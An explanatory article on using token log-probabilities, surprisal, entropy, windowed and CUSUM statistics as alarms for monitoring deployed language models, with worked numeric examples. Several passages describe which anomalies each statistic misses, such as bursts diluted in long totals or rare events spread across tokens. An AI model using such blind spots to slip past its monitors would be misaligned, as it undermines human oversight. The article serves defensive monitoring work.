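# Sequence-level likelihood as a monitoring signal for deployed language models

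## What is the log-probability of a transcript, and how could a monitor use it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants write replies by using these probabilities to choose each piece. The same probabilities can be used to measure how predictable an existing text is. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities for the pieces that actually appear in a conversation gives its log-probability. Companies that run language models for the public need to find attacks, malfunctions and misuse among many ordinary requests, and they could use this number, or a variant of it, to trigger an automatic alarm.

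Such an alarm evaluates a transcript, the full record of one interaction. A transcript consists of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the user's input, any results from a search engine or other tool, and the model's output.

### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries in current models. At each position, the network takes all the preceding tokens as input and outputs a next-token distribution, which gives each vocabulary entry a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1. The system generates text by picking a token from this distribution, appending it and running the network again. It can also score existing text by looking up the probability of the token that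 actually comes next at each position.

The chain rule of probability turns these separate numbers into a probability for the whole text. In the notation of Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, it reads:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\,P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A product of hundreds of numbers below 1 soon becomes too small to handle, so in practice everyone takes logarithms, and the product becomes a sum:

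$$\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This sum is the sequence log-probability. It is exact and does not depend on who wrote the text. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) points out that the rule holds for any generative model, whether or not the tokens were generated sequentially. A monitor can therefore score a user's message or a web page in the same way as the model's own reply.

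The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprisal, a measure that goes back to Claude Shannon. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, when the logarithm is natural. The sum of the surprisals of all tokens in a sequence is the cumulative log-loss, which is the negative of the sequence's log-probability.

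Suppose a user asks where a parcel is, and the model replies with four tokens, "It arrived on Tuesday". The probabilities here are made up:

| Token | Probability given what came before | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| arrived | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| on | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Tuesday | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Whole reply | 0.004 (product) | 5.52 (sum) |

The four-token reply has a sequence log-probability of −5.52 nats, so its cumulative log-loss is 5.52 nats and its mean surprisal is 5.52 / 4 = 1.38 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of mean surprisal, here about 3.98, which means the reply was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens.

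Perplexity is used because total log-probabilities are hard to compare between texts of different lengths. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of *War and Peace*, which will inevitably get a far smaller probability than *The Little Prince* because it is longer. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens removes this effect. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, equal to the vocabulary's size if it spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, and infinite if it gives any token in the text a probability of zero.

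Perplexity loses additivity, which *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) notes as the mathematical advantage of surprisal. If the last token of the reply had been "Saturn", with a probability of 0.0001, the total surprisal would have risen from 5.52 to 12.43, and the whole increase of 6.91 could be attributed to that token. Perplexity would have risen from 3.98 to 22.4, a change that cannot be split into a sum of contributions from each token.

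### Entropy, or how much surprise was due

"Tuesday" may be an ordinary choice, even though it looks like the weak point of the reply in the table. Suppose that after "It arrived on" the model spreads nearly all its probability evenly over ten tokens, the seven days of the week and three others. Each of the ten then has a probability of about 0.1 and a surprisal of about 2.30, and no other token is more likely.

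Next-token entropy captures this. It is the average surprisal at a position, taken over the model's own distribution, with each possible token $v$ weighted by its probability:

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{context})\,\log P(v \mid \text{context})$$

For the ten even options, the entropy is about 2.30 nats, the same as the surprisal of "Tuesday". At the close of a letter, after the word "Kind", the model might give "regards" a probability of 0.9 and "wishes" 0.1, which makes the entropy only 0.33 nats. If "wishes" appears, its surprisal is also 2.30 nats, but that is about seven times the average for the position. "Wishes" is therefore unusual for its position while "Tuesday" is not, even though both have a probability of 0.1.

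Surprisal describes the token that occurred, while entropy describes the model's distribution over possible next tokens, so a monitor can compute entropy before knowing which token comes next. *Token Buncher* (2025) makes the same distinction between perplexity and entropy. When a model samples text from its own distribution, surprisal and entropy agree on average, and in long samples they are nearly always close (information theorists call the set of such samples the typical set).

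In *Oddballness*, Gralinski, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2025) built an anomaly detector on this kind of difference. It scores how strange a token is under the model's distribution instead of how improbable it is. Without labelled examples, it detected grammatical errors better than a search for low-probability tokens did. Grammar is a narrow test, but the result shows that the distinction can affect how well a detector works.

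### Three choices in every monitor

Anyone building a monitor on these quantities has to decide which part of the transcript to score, which model to score it with, and what to do when the monitor flags something.

The chain rule lets the score split cleanly at the point where the input $x$ ends and the output $y$ begins:

$$\log P(x, y) = \log P(x) + \log P(y \mid x)$$

The first term measures how predictable the input was, and the second measures how predictable the output was given the input. Conditioning on the input can change the output's log-probability enormously. Suppose a user pastes in a code of twenty random letters and digits and asks the model to repeat it. If each character is its own token and the model copies each with 99% confidence, the output's negative log-probability is about 0.2 nats in total. Without the prompt, it would be around 83 nats, since each character is one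 of 62 roughly equally likely possibilities. A monitor that scores only the output given the input would not flag this reply, while one that scores the input would count the full 83 nats there.

Neither scoring the input nor scoring the output is better in general. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tried to detect unfamiliar material in summarisation and translation, mostly with scores built from the models' internal representations of a text. Output scores worked better for summarisation, and input scores worked better for translation.

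There is also some evidence for examining the input and output together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced two classifiers, one for inputs and one that saw only outputs, with a single classifier that reads the output in the context of its input. Testers hired to break the defences found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the replacement, so the rate roughly halved. However, two is a small count, and the systems guarded different versions of Claude. Both systems also used trained classifiers rather than likelihood scores, so only the reason for the change applies to a likelihood monitor, namely that some outputs look harmless until one reads the input.

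A log-probability is always relative to the model that computes it, so an operator must choose a scoring model. The obvious choice is the deployed model, which already computes a distribution at each step of its reply. If the provider keeps those probabilities private, the operator has to use a separate model. Ren and colleagues tried both on translations, comparing the translation model's own perplexity with that of Prism, an independent translation model covering 39 languages. A third option is to train a model on the operator's own ordinary data. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025) did this for message logs from the onboard computers of vehicles, starting from random weights, and marked as anomalous any token whose perplexity exceeded a fixed value. Theory gives some support to this approach. Zhang and colleagues explain, under the name of cross-entropy, that the average surprisal of text from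 a given source is lowest when the scoring model's probabilities match the source. A model fitted to ordinary traffic therefore gives that traffic low surprisal, but it may give other text low surprisal too.

After a flag, the operator can block the reply, send the transcript to a human reviewer, or run a second classifier that uses more compute. If the operator blocks the reply, every mistake is visible to a customer. Mistakes matter much less when a flag only triggers a second classifier, which is why Cunningham and colleagues could let a low-compute first stage pass on about 10% of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2001 object detector whose low-compute first layer rejected most of the negative cases. In Google DeepMind's version, according to *Exstill* (2026), a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations sends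 about 8% of traffic to a full language model. A likelihood score could also serve as the first stage, which would be much easier than deciding on its own whom to refuse.

### Thresholds and errors

A score becomes an alarm when the operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Say a monitor uses mean surprisal with a threshold of 3 nats, and that among 10,010 transcripts there are 10 that the operator would really want to see. Invented counts again:

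| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Anomalous | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary transcripts that the monitor flags, which is 100 / 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate is 6 / 10, or 60%. Because anomalies are so rare, only 6 of the 106 flagged transcripts are anomalous, so a reviewer who opens a flagged transcript at random will find nothing wrong about 94% of the time, however skilled the reviewer is.

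Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies. Operators often decide how many false alarms they can handle and set the threshold to match. In web security, *Escalate or Close* (2026) reports setting thresholds so that a two-stage screen would escalate 5% of a calibration sample of ordinary web requests. On fresh ordinary requests, the screen escalated between 4.2% and 5.5%. This method requires a sample of normal traffic but no examples of attacks.

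The tolerable false-positive rate depends on what a flag triggers. At ten million requests a day, a rate of 1% means about 100,000 false alarms daily, which a second classifier might handle but a team of human reviewers could not. For comparison, the finished system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 5,000 flags a day at the same volume.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. For example, if the ordinary scores are 1.2, 1.5 and 2.9 and the anomalous scores are 2.4 and 3.3, the anomalous score is higher in five of the six possible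 pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value below 0.5 means that ordinary cases tend to score higher than anomalous ones.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at a low false-positive rate. If every anomalous transcript scored higher than exactly 90% of the ordinary ones, the AUROC would be 0.90. But a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts would catch no anomalous ones, because every anomalous transcript would score below it. A monitor that has to run at a low false-positive rate should therefore be judged by its detection rate at that false-positive rate.

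### Why anyone would want this signal

Anthropic's classifiers learn from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, which somebody has to write or generate, and which cover the kinds of harm that somebody thought of. A likelihood score needs no examples of harm, only a language model and enough ordinary traffic to set a threshold, and in principle it can flag a problem that nobody anticipated. The model also already computes the probabilities as it writes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses log-probabilities for a related job, checking whether a provider has quietly changed the model it serves, because existing audits cost too much to repeat regularly.

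Monitoring with this score assumes that the scoring model gives low probability to the transcripts an operator wants to see, which are those that are harmful, broken or tampered with. Ren and colleagues tested whether perplexity could detect unfamiliar material, using a summarisation model tuned on BBC articles. The model's summaries of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, so perplexity detected the unfamiliar articles with an AUROC of only 0.424. For informal stories from Reddit, the AUROC was 0.909. Whether low probability picks out the transcripts an operator wants to see therefore seems to depend on the kind of trouble the operator is looking for.

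## How do token probabilities combine over a whole transcript?

Suppose a model's ordinary 1,000-token reply has an average next-token entropy of 0.5 nats, and each token's surprisal varies around the entropy at its position with a standard deviation of 1.2 nats. (These figures are invented.) The cumulative log-loss is then about 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 nats. Because high and low surprisals partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the length. Here it is 1.2 × √1,000, or about 38 nats.

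A log-loss of 500 nats corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. Replies one standard deviation to either side have probabilities of about 10⁻²⁰¹ and 10⁻²³⁴, so every ordinary reply of this kind is extremely improbable. Similarly, every shuffle of a 52-card pack produces an order that had a probability of only about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷.

An operator therefore can't learn anything from a tiny total probability alone, but can compare the total log-loss with its expected value. If a 1,000-token reply has an expected log-loss of 500 nats and an actual log-loss of 600, the excess is about 2.6 standard deviations, and the reply might be worth reviewing.

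| Tokens | Expected log-loss (nats) | Standard deviation of the total | Standard deviation of the mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 12 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 38 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 120 | 0.012 |

Dividing by length helps, but it does not make short and long texts directly comparable. A mean surprisal of 0.6 nats is less than one standard deviation above expectation in a 100-token reply but more than eight in a 10,000-token reply.

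### Why mean surprisal approaches mean entropy

The square-root rule needs a different justification for tokens than for dice rolls, because tokens are not independent. One token can change every distribution after it. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The sun". If the model continues with "also", the next word is "rises" with probability 0.88, because of Hemingway's title, compared with 0.001 if it continues with "is".

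The justification uses excess surprisal. Write $s_t$ for the surprisal of the token at position $t$ and $H_t$ for the next-token entropy there. The excess at that position is $d_t = s_t - H_t$, and the excess for the whole text is the sum:

$$M_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (s_t - H_t)$$

Because entropy is average surprisal, the expected value of $d_t$ is zero whenever the model samples its token from its own distribution, whatever text came before. Mathematicians call a running total with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can change the stakes after every round, based on everything so far, and the expected gain from the next round is still zero.

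It follows that the excesses at two different positions are uncorrelated. Take an earlier position $s$ and a later one $t$. Once the text before $t$ is fixed, $d_s$ is a known number while $d_t$ still averages zero, so their product averages zero too. The variances therefore add up, just as they do for independent events:

$$\mathrm{Var}(M_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{E}[v_t]$$

Here $v_t$ is the variance of the surprisal at position $t$, given the text so far. If no $v_t$ exceeds some constant $v$, the variance of $M_n/n$ is at most $v/n$. Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity lands more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most $1/k^2$. Applied to $M_n/n$, it gives:

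$$P\left(\left|\frac{M_n}{n}\right| > \varepsilon\right) \le \frac{v}{n\varepsilon^2}$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as the text gets longer, so mean surprisal approaches mean entropy. If $v$ is 1.44, the mean surprisal of a 1,000-token reply has at most a 10% chance of differing from its mean entropy by more than 0.12 nats. For 10,000 tokens, the chance is at most 1%. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai prove this result in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, where they call it an asymptotic equipartition property. They obtain the constant by assuming that every token the model can produce has a probability above some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰.

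The name comes from an older theorem about independent symbols. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) gives the classical version, in which nearly all the probability falls on a typical set of about $e^{NS}$ strings, where $N$ is the length and $S$ is the entropy per symbol. In the 1,000-token example, the typical set would contain roughly $e^{500}$ strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $e^{10{,}820}$ strings of that length, so the typical set would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁸² of the total.

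*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) explains that the classical theorem does not formally cover language models. The theorem requires a source whose statistics stay the same from position to position and show up in any sufficiently long sample. A model that conditions on its context and eventually stops generating is not such a source. The martingale argument avoids this requirement by comparing each text's log-probability with the entropies along that text, instead of with a fixed constant.

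A reply full of standard legal wording might average 0.1 nats of entropy per token and a poem 2 nats, and both can be typical. The 38 nats in the example measure only the spread around a given reply's entropy. Totals across real traffic would spread much more widely, because replies differ in entropy.

The argument also depends on the model having drawn the tokens from the same distribution that the monitor uses for scoring. User messages need not meet this condition, and in many systems replies don't either, because the system favours likely tokens more strongly than the raw probabilities do. Suppose a model always writes the most likely token, at positions where that token has a probability of 0.9 and one alternative has 0.1. Each token then has a surprisal of 0.11 nats against an entropy of 0.33, and after 1,000 such positions the total excess of surprisal over entropy is about −220 nats.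 An operator who scores replies with the raw probabilities would see this drift in normal output.

### Typical text in practice

Mudireddy and colleagues tested the result on two open models, GPT-2 and the larger Llama 3.1 8B. At each step they kept the 100 most likely tokens, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, drew one token and saved the distribution. GPT-2 generated up to 512 tokens per text and Llama up to 10,240. They then compared each text's mean surprisal with its mean entropy and judged the difference against the log-deviation, which is the square root of the sum of the variances $v_t$ over the text, divided by the number of tokens.

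In all the published plots, the models' own texts stayed within two log-deviations of the mean entropy. The plots are a selection from a few hundred runs, but they include a series from consecutive random seeds, which is some protection against cherry-picking. Even the very long texts that were repetitive and ungrammatical stayed within this band. The theorem predicts this because it concerns only how the model chose its tokens. A monitor based on excess surprisal may therefore miss a model that has started to write nonsense, if the nonsense comes from the model's own distribution.

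For text from other sources, the mean surprisal under Llama's probabilities differed from the mean entropy. It was several log-deviations higher for an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text written by ChatGPT, which the paper calls under-typical. It was several log-deviations lower for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which were over-typical. The mean entropy of the *Alice* excerpt was only 0.11 bits (0.08 nats) per token, which means that, on average, Llama gave nearly all the probability to one next token. The researchers conclude that Llama had memorised both books in training.

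Four outside texts are enough to show that deviations occur in both directions, but too few to show how often a monitor would detect them. Memorisation is a convincing explanation when a long passage written by a human is over-typical, but over-typical text can have other causes, as the drift in the most-likely-token example shows.

The *Alice* excerpt also shows that a text can be "over-typical" even if the model would rarely write it. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reproducing 1,000 tokens exactly. Mudireddy and colleagues estimate that a sampled text would diverge from the original after about 100 tokens.

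### A threshold with a gap in its proof

Mudireddy and colleagues also propose a threshold: if a text's mean surprisal is more than three log-deviations above its mean entropy, they conclude that the model did not write it. They cite Chebyshev's inequality as a guarantee that at most 1/9 (11%) of the model's own texts would fall outside three log-deviations.

The guarantee does not follow from the derivation above. That derivation uses the expected variance, averaged over everything the model might have written, so it is the same for every text. The log-deviation uses the variance realised on one particular text, which is random and can be linked to the excess. The researchers warn against treating the log-deviation as an ordinary standard deviation. To get around the problem, they imagine an auxiliary model that draws each token independently from the distribution at that position in one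 fixed text. Chebyshev's inequality holds for the auxiliary model, but the bound does not carry over to the real model, which has different distributions and variances when it generates other texts.

A model that writes only two tokens provides a counterexample. Its first token is a common one with probability 0.91 and a rare one with probability 0.09. After the rare token, the second token is certain. After the common token, the model writes one common token with probability 0.91 and spreads the other 0.09 evenly over 10,000 tokens.

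| Text | Share of output | Excess surprisal (nats) | Realised deviation (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token, then the certain one | 9.0% | 2.11 | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| Common token, then one of the 10,000 | 8.2% | 10.28 | 3.36 | 3.1 |

Both kinds of text exceed three realised deviations, and together they make up 17.2% of the output, well over the 11% bound. With the expected variance, the standard deviation is 3.21 nats for every text. Only the second kind then exceeds three deviations, and it makes up 8.2% of the output, which is within the bound. The bound fails with the realised variance because a text can contain an early surprise and then become completely predictable, so its later tokens add nothing to the variance.

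The threshold may still work well, because the published GPT-2 and Llama texts never came near it and real models are not designed to violate the bound. But the 11% is only a rule of thumb until tests on the system's own output confirm it. Averaging the realised variance over many sampled replies would also estimate the expected variance, which Chebyshev's inequality requires.

Radvand and colleagues offer a bound that avoids the problem. It depends only on the length of the text, the tolerance and the size of the vocabulary, $K$. For small tolerances $t$, it reads:

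$$P\left(\left|\frac{M_n}{n}\right| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n t^2}{2c^2(\ln K)^2}\right), \qquad c = \frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\ln 2} \approx 8.16$$

Surprisal has no upper limit, which is the main obstacle in the proof. To overcome it, the proof relies on the fact that a model rarely draws tokens to which it gives tiny probabilities. The bound falls exponentially with length, much faster than Chebyshev's in the long run, but its constants make it useless for ordinary transcripts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the bound is above 1 for a 1,000-token text, so it rules out nothing. It reaches 1% at about 8 million tokens, while Chebyshev's inequality, with an expected variance of 1.44, reaches 1% at 14,400.

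### The likeliest text is not typical

A model's long outputs are typically far less probable than its single most probable text. Mudireddy and colleagues describe a toy model with two tokens that repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The most probable 1,000-token text never switches, and its probability is about 10⁻⁴⁶. A typical text switches about 100 times and has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴¹. The text with no switches is far more probable than any one typical text, but there are so many typical texts that the model almost always writes one of them.

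In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found an extreme case in real translation models. Translation programs usually find a probable output with a shortcut such as greedy search, which takes the most likely token at each step, or beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Each extra token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could drop any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far.

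In an exact search for the most probable German translations of 2,169 English sentences, the top result was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, meaning the model stops before writing a word. This happened for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Greedy search missed the most probable translation in 73.6% of cases, which led to better translations. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, beam search scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1.

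Stahlberg and Byrne regard the high probability that models give to empty translations as a serious fault. That seems right, although part of the effect comes from multiplying probabilities over more tokens in longer translations. Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 1 in 1,000. A good 20-token translation with a mean surprisal of 0.5 nats has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The empty translation is more probable than any one such translation, even if the good ones together account for nearly all the model's output. Dividing by length did not fully solve the problem. On the subset of sentences where the researchers tried it, exact search produced translations of about the right length but scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

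These were translation systems from 2019, and today's chatbots are much better models. Still, there is evidence from open-ended writing that very probable text tends to be bad. Meister and colleagues generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, using several methods of choosing tokens. Five people rated each text, with 200 examples per method and task. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt by averaging the log-loss of 100 samples.

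Human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around this entropy. The log-loss of the worst-rated machine texts tended to be much lower, which means they were too predictable to the model. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly better ratings than the rest, and the clustering persisted after the researchers divided by length. This is a reason to monitor for unusually low log-loss as well as high, because an alarm that responds only to high log-loss would miss the dull and repetitive text that people rated worst.

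### Choosing tokens and choosing sequences

Greedy search missed the best translation so often because the most likely token doesn't always begin the most likely text. Suppose the first token of a two-token reply is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten possible continuations, each with probability 0.1, while B has only one, with probability 1. Greedy search chooses A and produces a reply with probability 0.06, although the reply that begins with B has probability 0.4.

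The same difference arises when an operator lowers a model's temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens likelier still. A temperature of 0.5 squares each next-token probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. One could also square the probabilities of whole replies and rescale those, and the outcome is very different:

| | Replies beginning with A | Reply beginning with B |
|---|---|---|
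| Original probabilities | 60% | 40% |
| Squared token by token | 69% | 31% |
| Squared by whole reply | 18% | 82% |

Suppose a reply can start with token A, which has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely replies, or token B, which has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Squaring the token probabilities gives A a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16. Squaring the probability of each whole reply and then adding gives A a weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, while B's weight is still 0.16. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two procedures differ in general, contrary to what they describe as a common misconception. For a power $\alpha$, lowering the temperature adds up the probabilities of all the continuations of a token and then raises the sum to $\alpha$, whereas working on whole sequences raises each continuation's probability to $\alpha$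 before adding. The second procedure favours tokens that lead to a few very probable texts.

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "tap door", "tap cabinet" or "close door" with probability 0.3 each, or something irrelevant with probability 0.1. Lowering the temperature is meant to suppress the irrelevant answers. When it is applied one word at a time, it also suppresses "close door", because two of the actions start with "tap", which gives "tap" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, compared with 0.3 for "close". Applying the temperature to the probabilities of whole answers would keep the three actions equally likely.

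Sampling exactly from a power of the whole-sequence distribution is infeasible because it would require summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by picking a random position in a draft, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version based partly on how probable the two versions are. With a power of 4, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 74.8% of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.0% at the corresponding low temperature and 49.6% with ordinary sampling. The method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

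The gain does not appear everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports results for the same procedure on a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and on harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The procedure solved 10.0% of the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, no more than standard sampling, while greedy search solved 11.1%. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, which fits the finding that very probable text is often degenerate.

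At most positions in a text, unlike the choice between A and B, the next token is close to certain and both procedures choose the same one. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap between the two procedures mainly to a small number of high-entropy positions that occur in clusters. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a missing correction factor for each token, based on how probable its future continuations are. A monitor that reads a reply as it appears does not have this information. After one token, A looks more ordinary than B, with a surprisal of 0.51 nats against 0.92. After two tokens, B looks more ordinary, because every reply beginning with A has a total surprisal of 2.81 nats and the reply beginning with B still has 0.92.

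Subtracting entropy from surprisal changes the ranking again. The token entropies along an A reply sum to 2.98 nats, so its excess surprisal is −0.16 nats. Those along the B reply sum to only 0.67 nats, so its excess is +0.24 nats. The B reply is therefore more surprising relative to expectation, even though it is the most probable reply, so a monitor's results depend on which statistic it uses.

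### Strings and events

Operators rarely care about one exact string of tokens. They want to know whether the model refused a request, revealed a password or wrote working malware, and each of these is an event that many different strings can bring about. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of all those strings:

$$P(E \mid x) = \sum_{y \in E} P(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ runs over every reply that counts as the event $E$. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 99% of the time. A 30-token refusal with a mean surprisal of 0.5 nats has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, because the 99% is divided among millions of possible wordings. A compliant reply of the same length could easily have the same log-probability, even though compliance is 99 times rarer than refusal.

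A transcript's total surprisal sets only an upper limit on how rare an event in it was, because an event is at least as probable as any one string in which it occurs. So if a reply's total surprisal is 3 nats, whatever the model did in that reply had at least about a 5% chance of happening, given the prompt. If the total is 500 nats, the event could have been almost certain or almost impossible.

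For the same reason, a rare event can be hard to detect in the total. Suppose a model does something it would do only once in a million times with a given prompt, and the choice depends on a single token. That token adds about 13.8 nats, roughly a third of the 38-nat standard deviation of a 1,000-token reply. The total would hardly look unusual, although the token would stand out clearly from its neighbours. If the same rarity were spread evenly over 50 tokens, each would add less than 0.3 nats, and none would stand out.

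An operator can measure the probability of an event by sampling many replies to the same prompt and counting how often it occurs. This works well for a refusal rate of 10% or 50%, but for a one-in-a-million event, the operator needs about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. When the event depends entirely on the next token, as with a yes-or-no answer or the word "tap" in the example from Shih and colleagues, the operator can read its probability directly from the next-token distribution. The probability of "tap" is 0.6, twice that of any complete answer.

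## Which statistic of the token probabilities should raise the alarm?

Scoring a 1,000-token reply produces 1,000 surprisals, which a monitor has to reduce to one number that it can compare with a threshold. The simplest choices are the total, the mean and the maximum, which is the surprisal of the least probable token. A monitor can also slide a short window, such as five tokens, along the text and keep the highest window average. The exponential of that average is the windowed perplexity. The best choice depends mainly on whether the problem is concentrated in a few tokens or spread thinly over many.

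### Bursts and drifts

In the 1,000-token reply from the previous section, each token's surprisal has a standard deviation of 1.2 nats, and the total has a standard deviation of 38 nats. Suppose five adjacent tokens each have 6 nats more surprisal than expected, perhaps because of some gibberish in mid-sentence. This burst adds 30 nats to the total, which is only 0.8 standard deviations. The sum over a five-token window has a standard deviation of 1.2 × √5, or 2.7 nats, so the same burst raises the sum for its window by about 11 standard deviations.

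Now suppose that every token has 0.2 nats more surprisal than expected. The total rises by 200 nats, which is 5.3 times its standard deviation, but each token's surprisal rises by only 0.17 times its own standard deviation.

| What the monitor scores | Standard deviation (nats) | Burst, in standard deviations | Drift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.2 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Five-token window | 2.7 | 11.2 | 0.37 |
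| 100-token window | 12 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total of 1,000 tokens | 38 | 0.8 | 5.3 |

Length makes the difference larger. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation per token and $n$ the number of tokens, a burst of $B$ nats and a drift of $\delta$ nats per token shift the total by

$$\frac{B}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. A fixed burst therefore fades as one over the square root of the length, while a drift grows with the square root. In a 10,000-token reply, the burst would be 0.25 standard deviations of the total and the drift about 17. Using the mean instead of the total makes no difference at a given length, because it divides the signal and the noise by the same number.

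Checking the highest window average creates many chances for a false alarm, since a 1,000-token reply contains 996 five-token windows. If window averages followed a normal distribution, an operator who accepted false alarms in 1% of replies would need a threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, which the burst would still far exceed.

Odd tokens may be scattered through a sequence. *X-SPUR* (2026) describes an intrusion detector for in-car data networks that averages the top 3% or 5% of surprisals in a stretch of traffic, wherever they fall. Many attacks alter only a few fields of a data packet, and an average over the whole stretch would dilute their surprisals.

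### Drifts that start partway

A total also dilutes a drift that starts late. If a 10,000-token transcript drifts by 0.2 nats per token over its last 1,000 tokens only, the total rises by 200 nats, which is just 1.7 standard deviations at that length. The CUSUM, or cumulative sum, is a standard method for this problem. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply it to the next-token entropies of user prompts. With excess surprisal $d_t$, which is surprisal minus entropy, the recursion is

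$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + d_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The slack $k$ is a small amount that the monitor subtracts at every token, so that in ordinary text the sum keeps falling back to zero. Once a drift starts, the sum rises on average by the drift minus the slack.

With a slack of 0.1 nats, a drift of 0.2 nats per token raises the CUSUM by about 0.1 nats per token, so it reaches a threshold of 70 nats after roughly 700 tokens. If ordinary excesses were independent and normally distributed, this threshold would cause false alarms in fewer than 1% of 10,000-token transcripts. A threshold on the total with a 1% false-positive rate would catch the same drift only about a quarter of the time. The CUSUM's last reset to zero before the alarm also gives an estimate of where the drift began.

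This CUSUM would miss the 30-nat burst, which is well below 70 nats. Operators who worry about both could run a CUSUM alongside a short window and split the false alarms they can tolerate between the two.

### Heavy tails

Surprisals do not follow a normal distribution, which would make 11 standard deviations all but impossible. They cannot fall below zero, they have no upper limit, and the vocabulary contains a long tail of rare tokens. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) reports that for Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia articles, beyond the few most likely tokens, a token's probability was roughly proportional to its rank to the power of −1.8.

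In a power law with that exponent, the chance that a token's surprisal reaches a given level falls by only about 36% for each extra nat. In a normal distribution, the chance falls by a larger percentage with each extra nat. With a standard deviation of 1.2 nats, a normal distribution would produce a token 6 nats above expectation about once in 3.5 million tokens, while an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation would produce one about once in 400. An alarm on the maximum, with a threshold based on the normal distribution, would therefore be useless, because it would go off on most ordinary 1,000-token replies.

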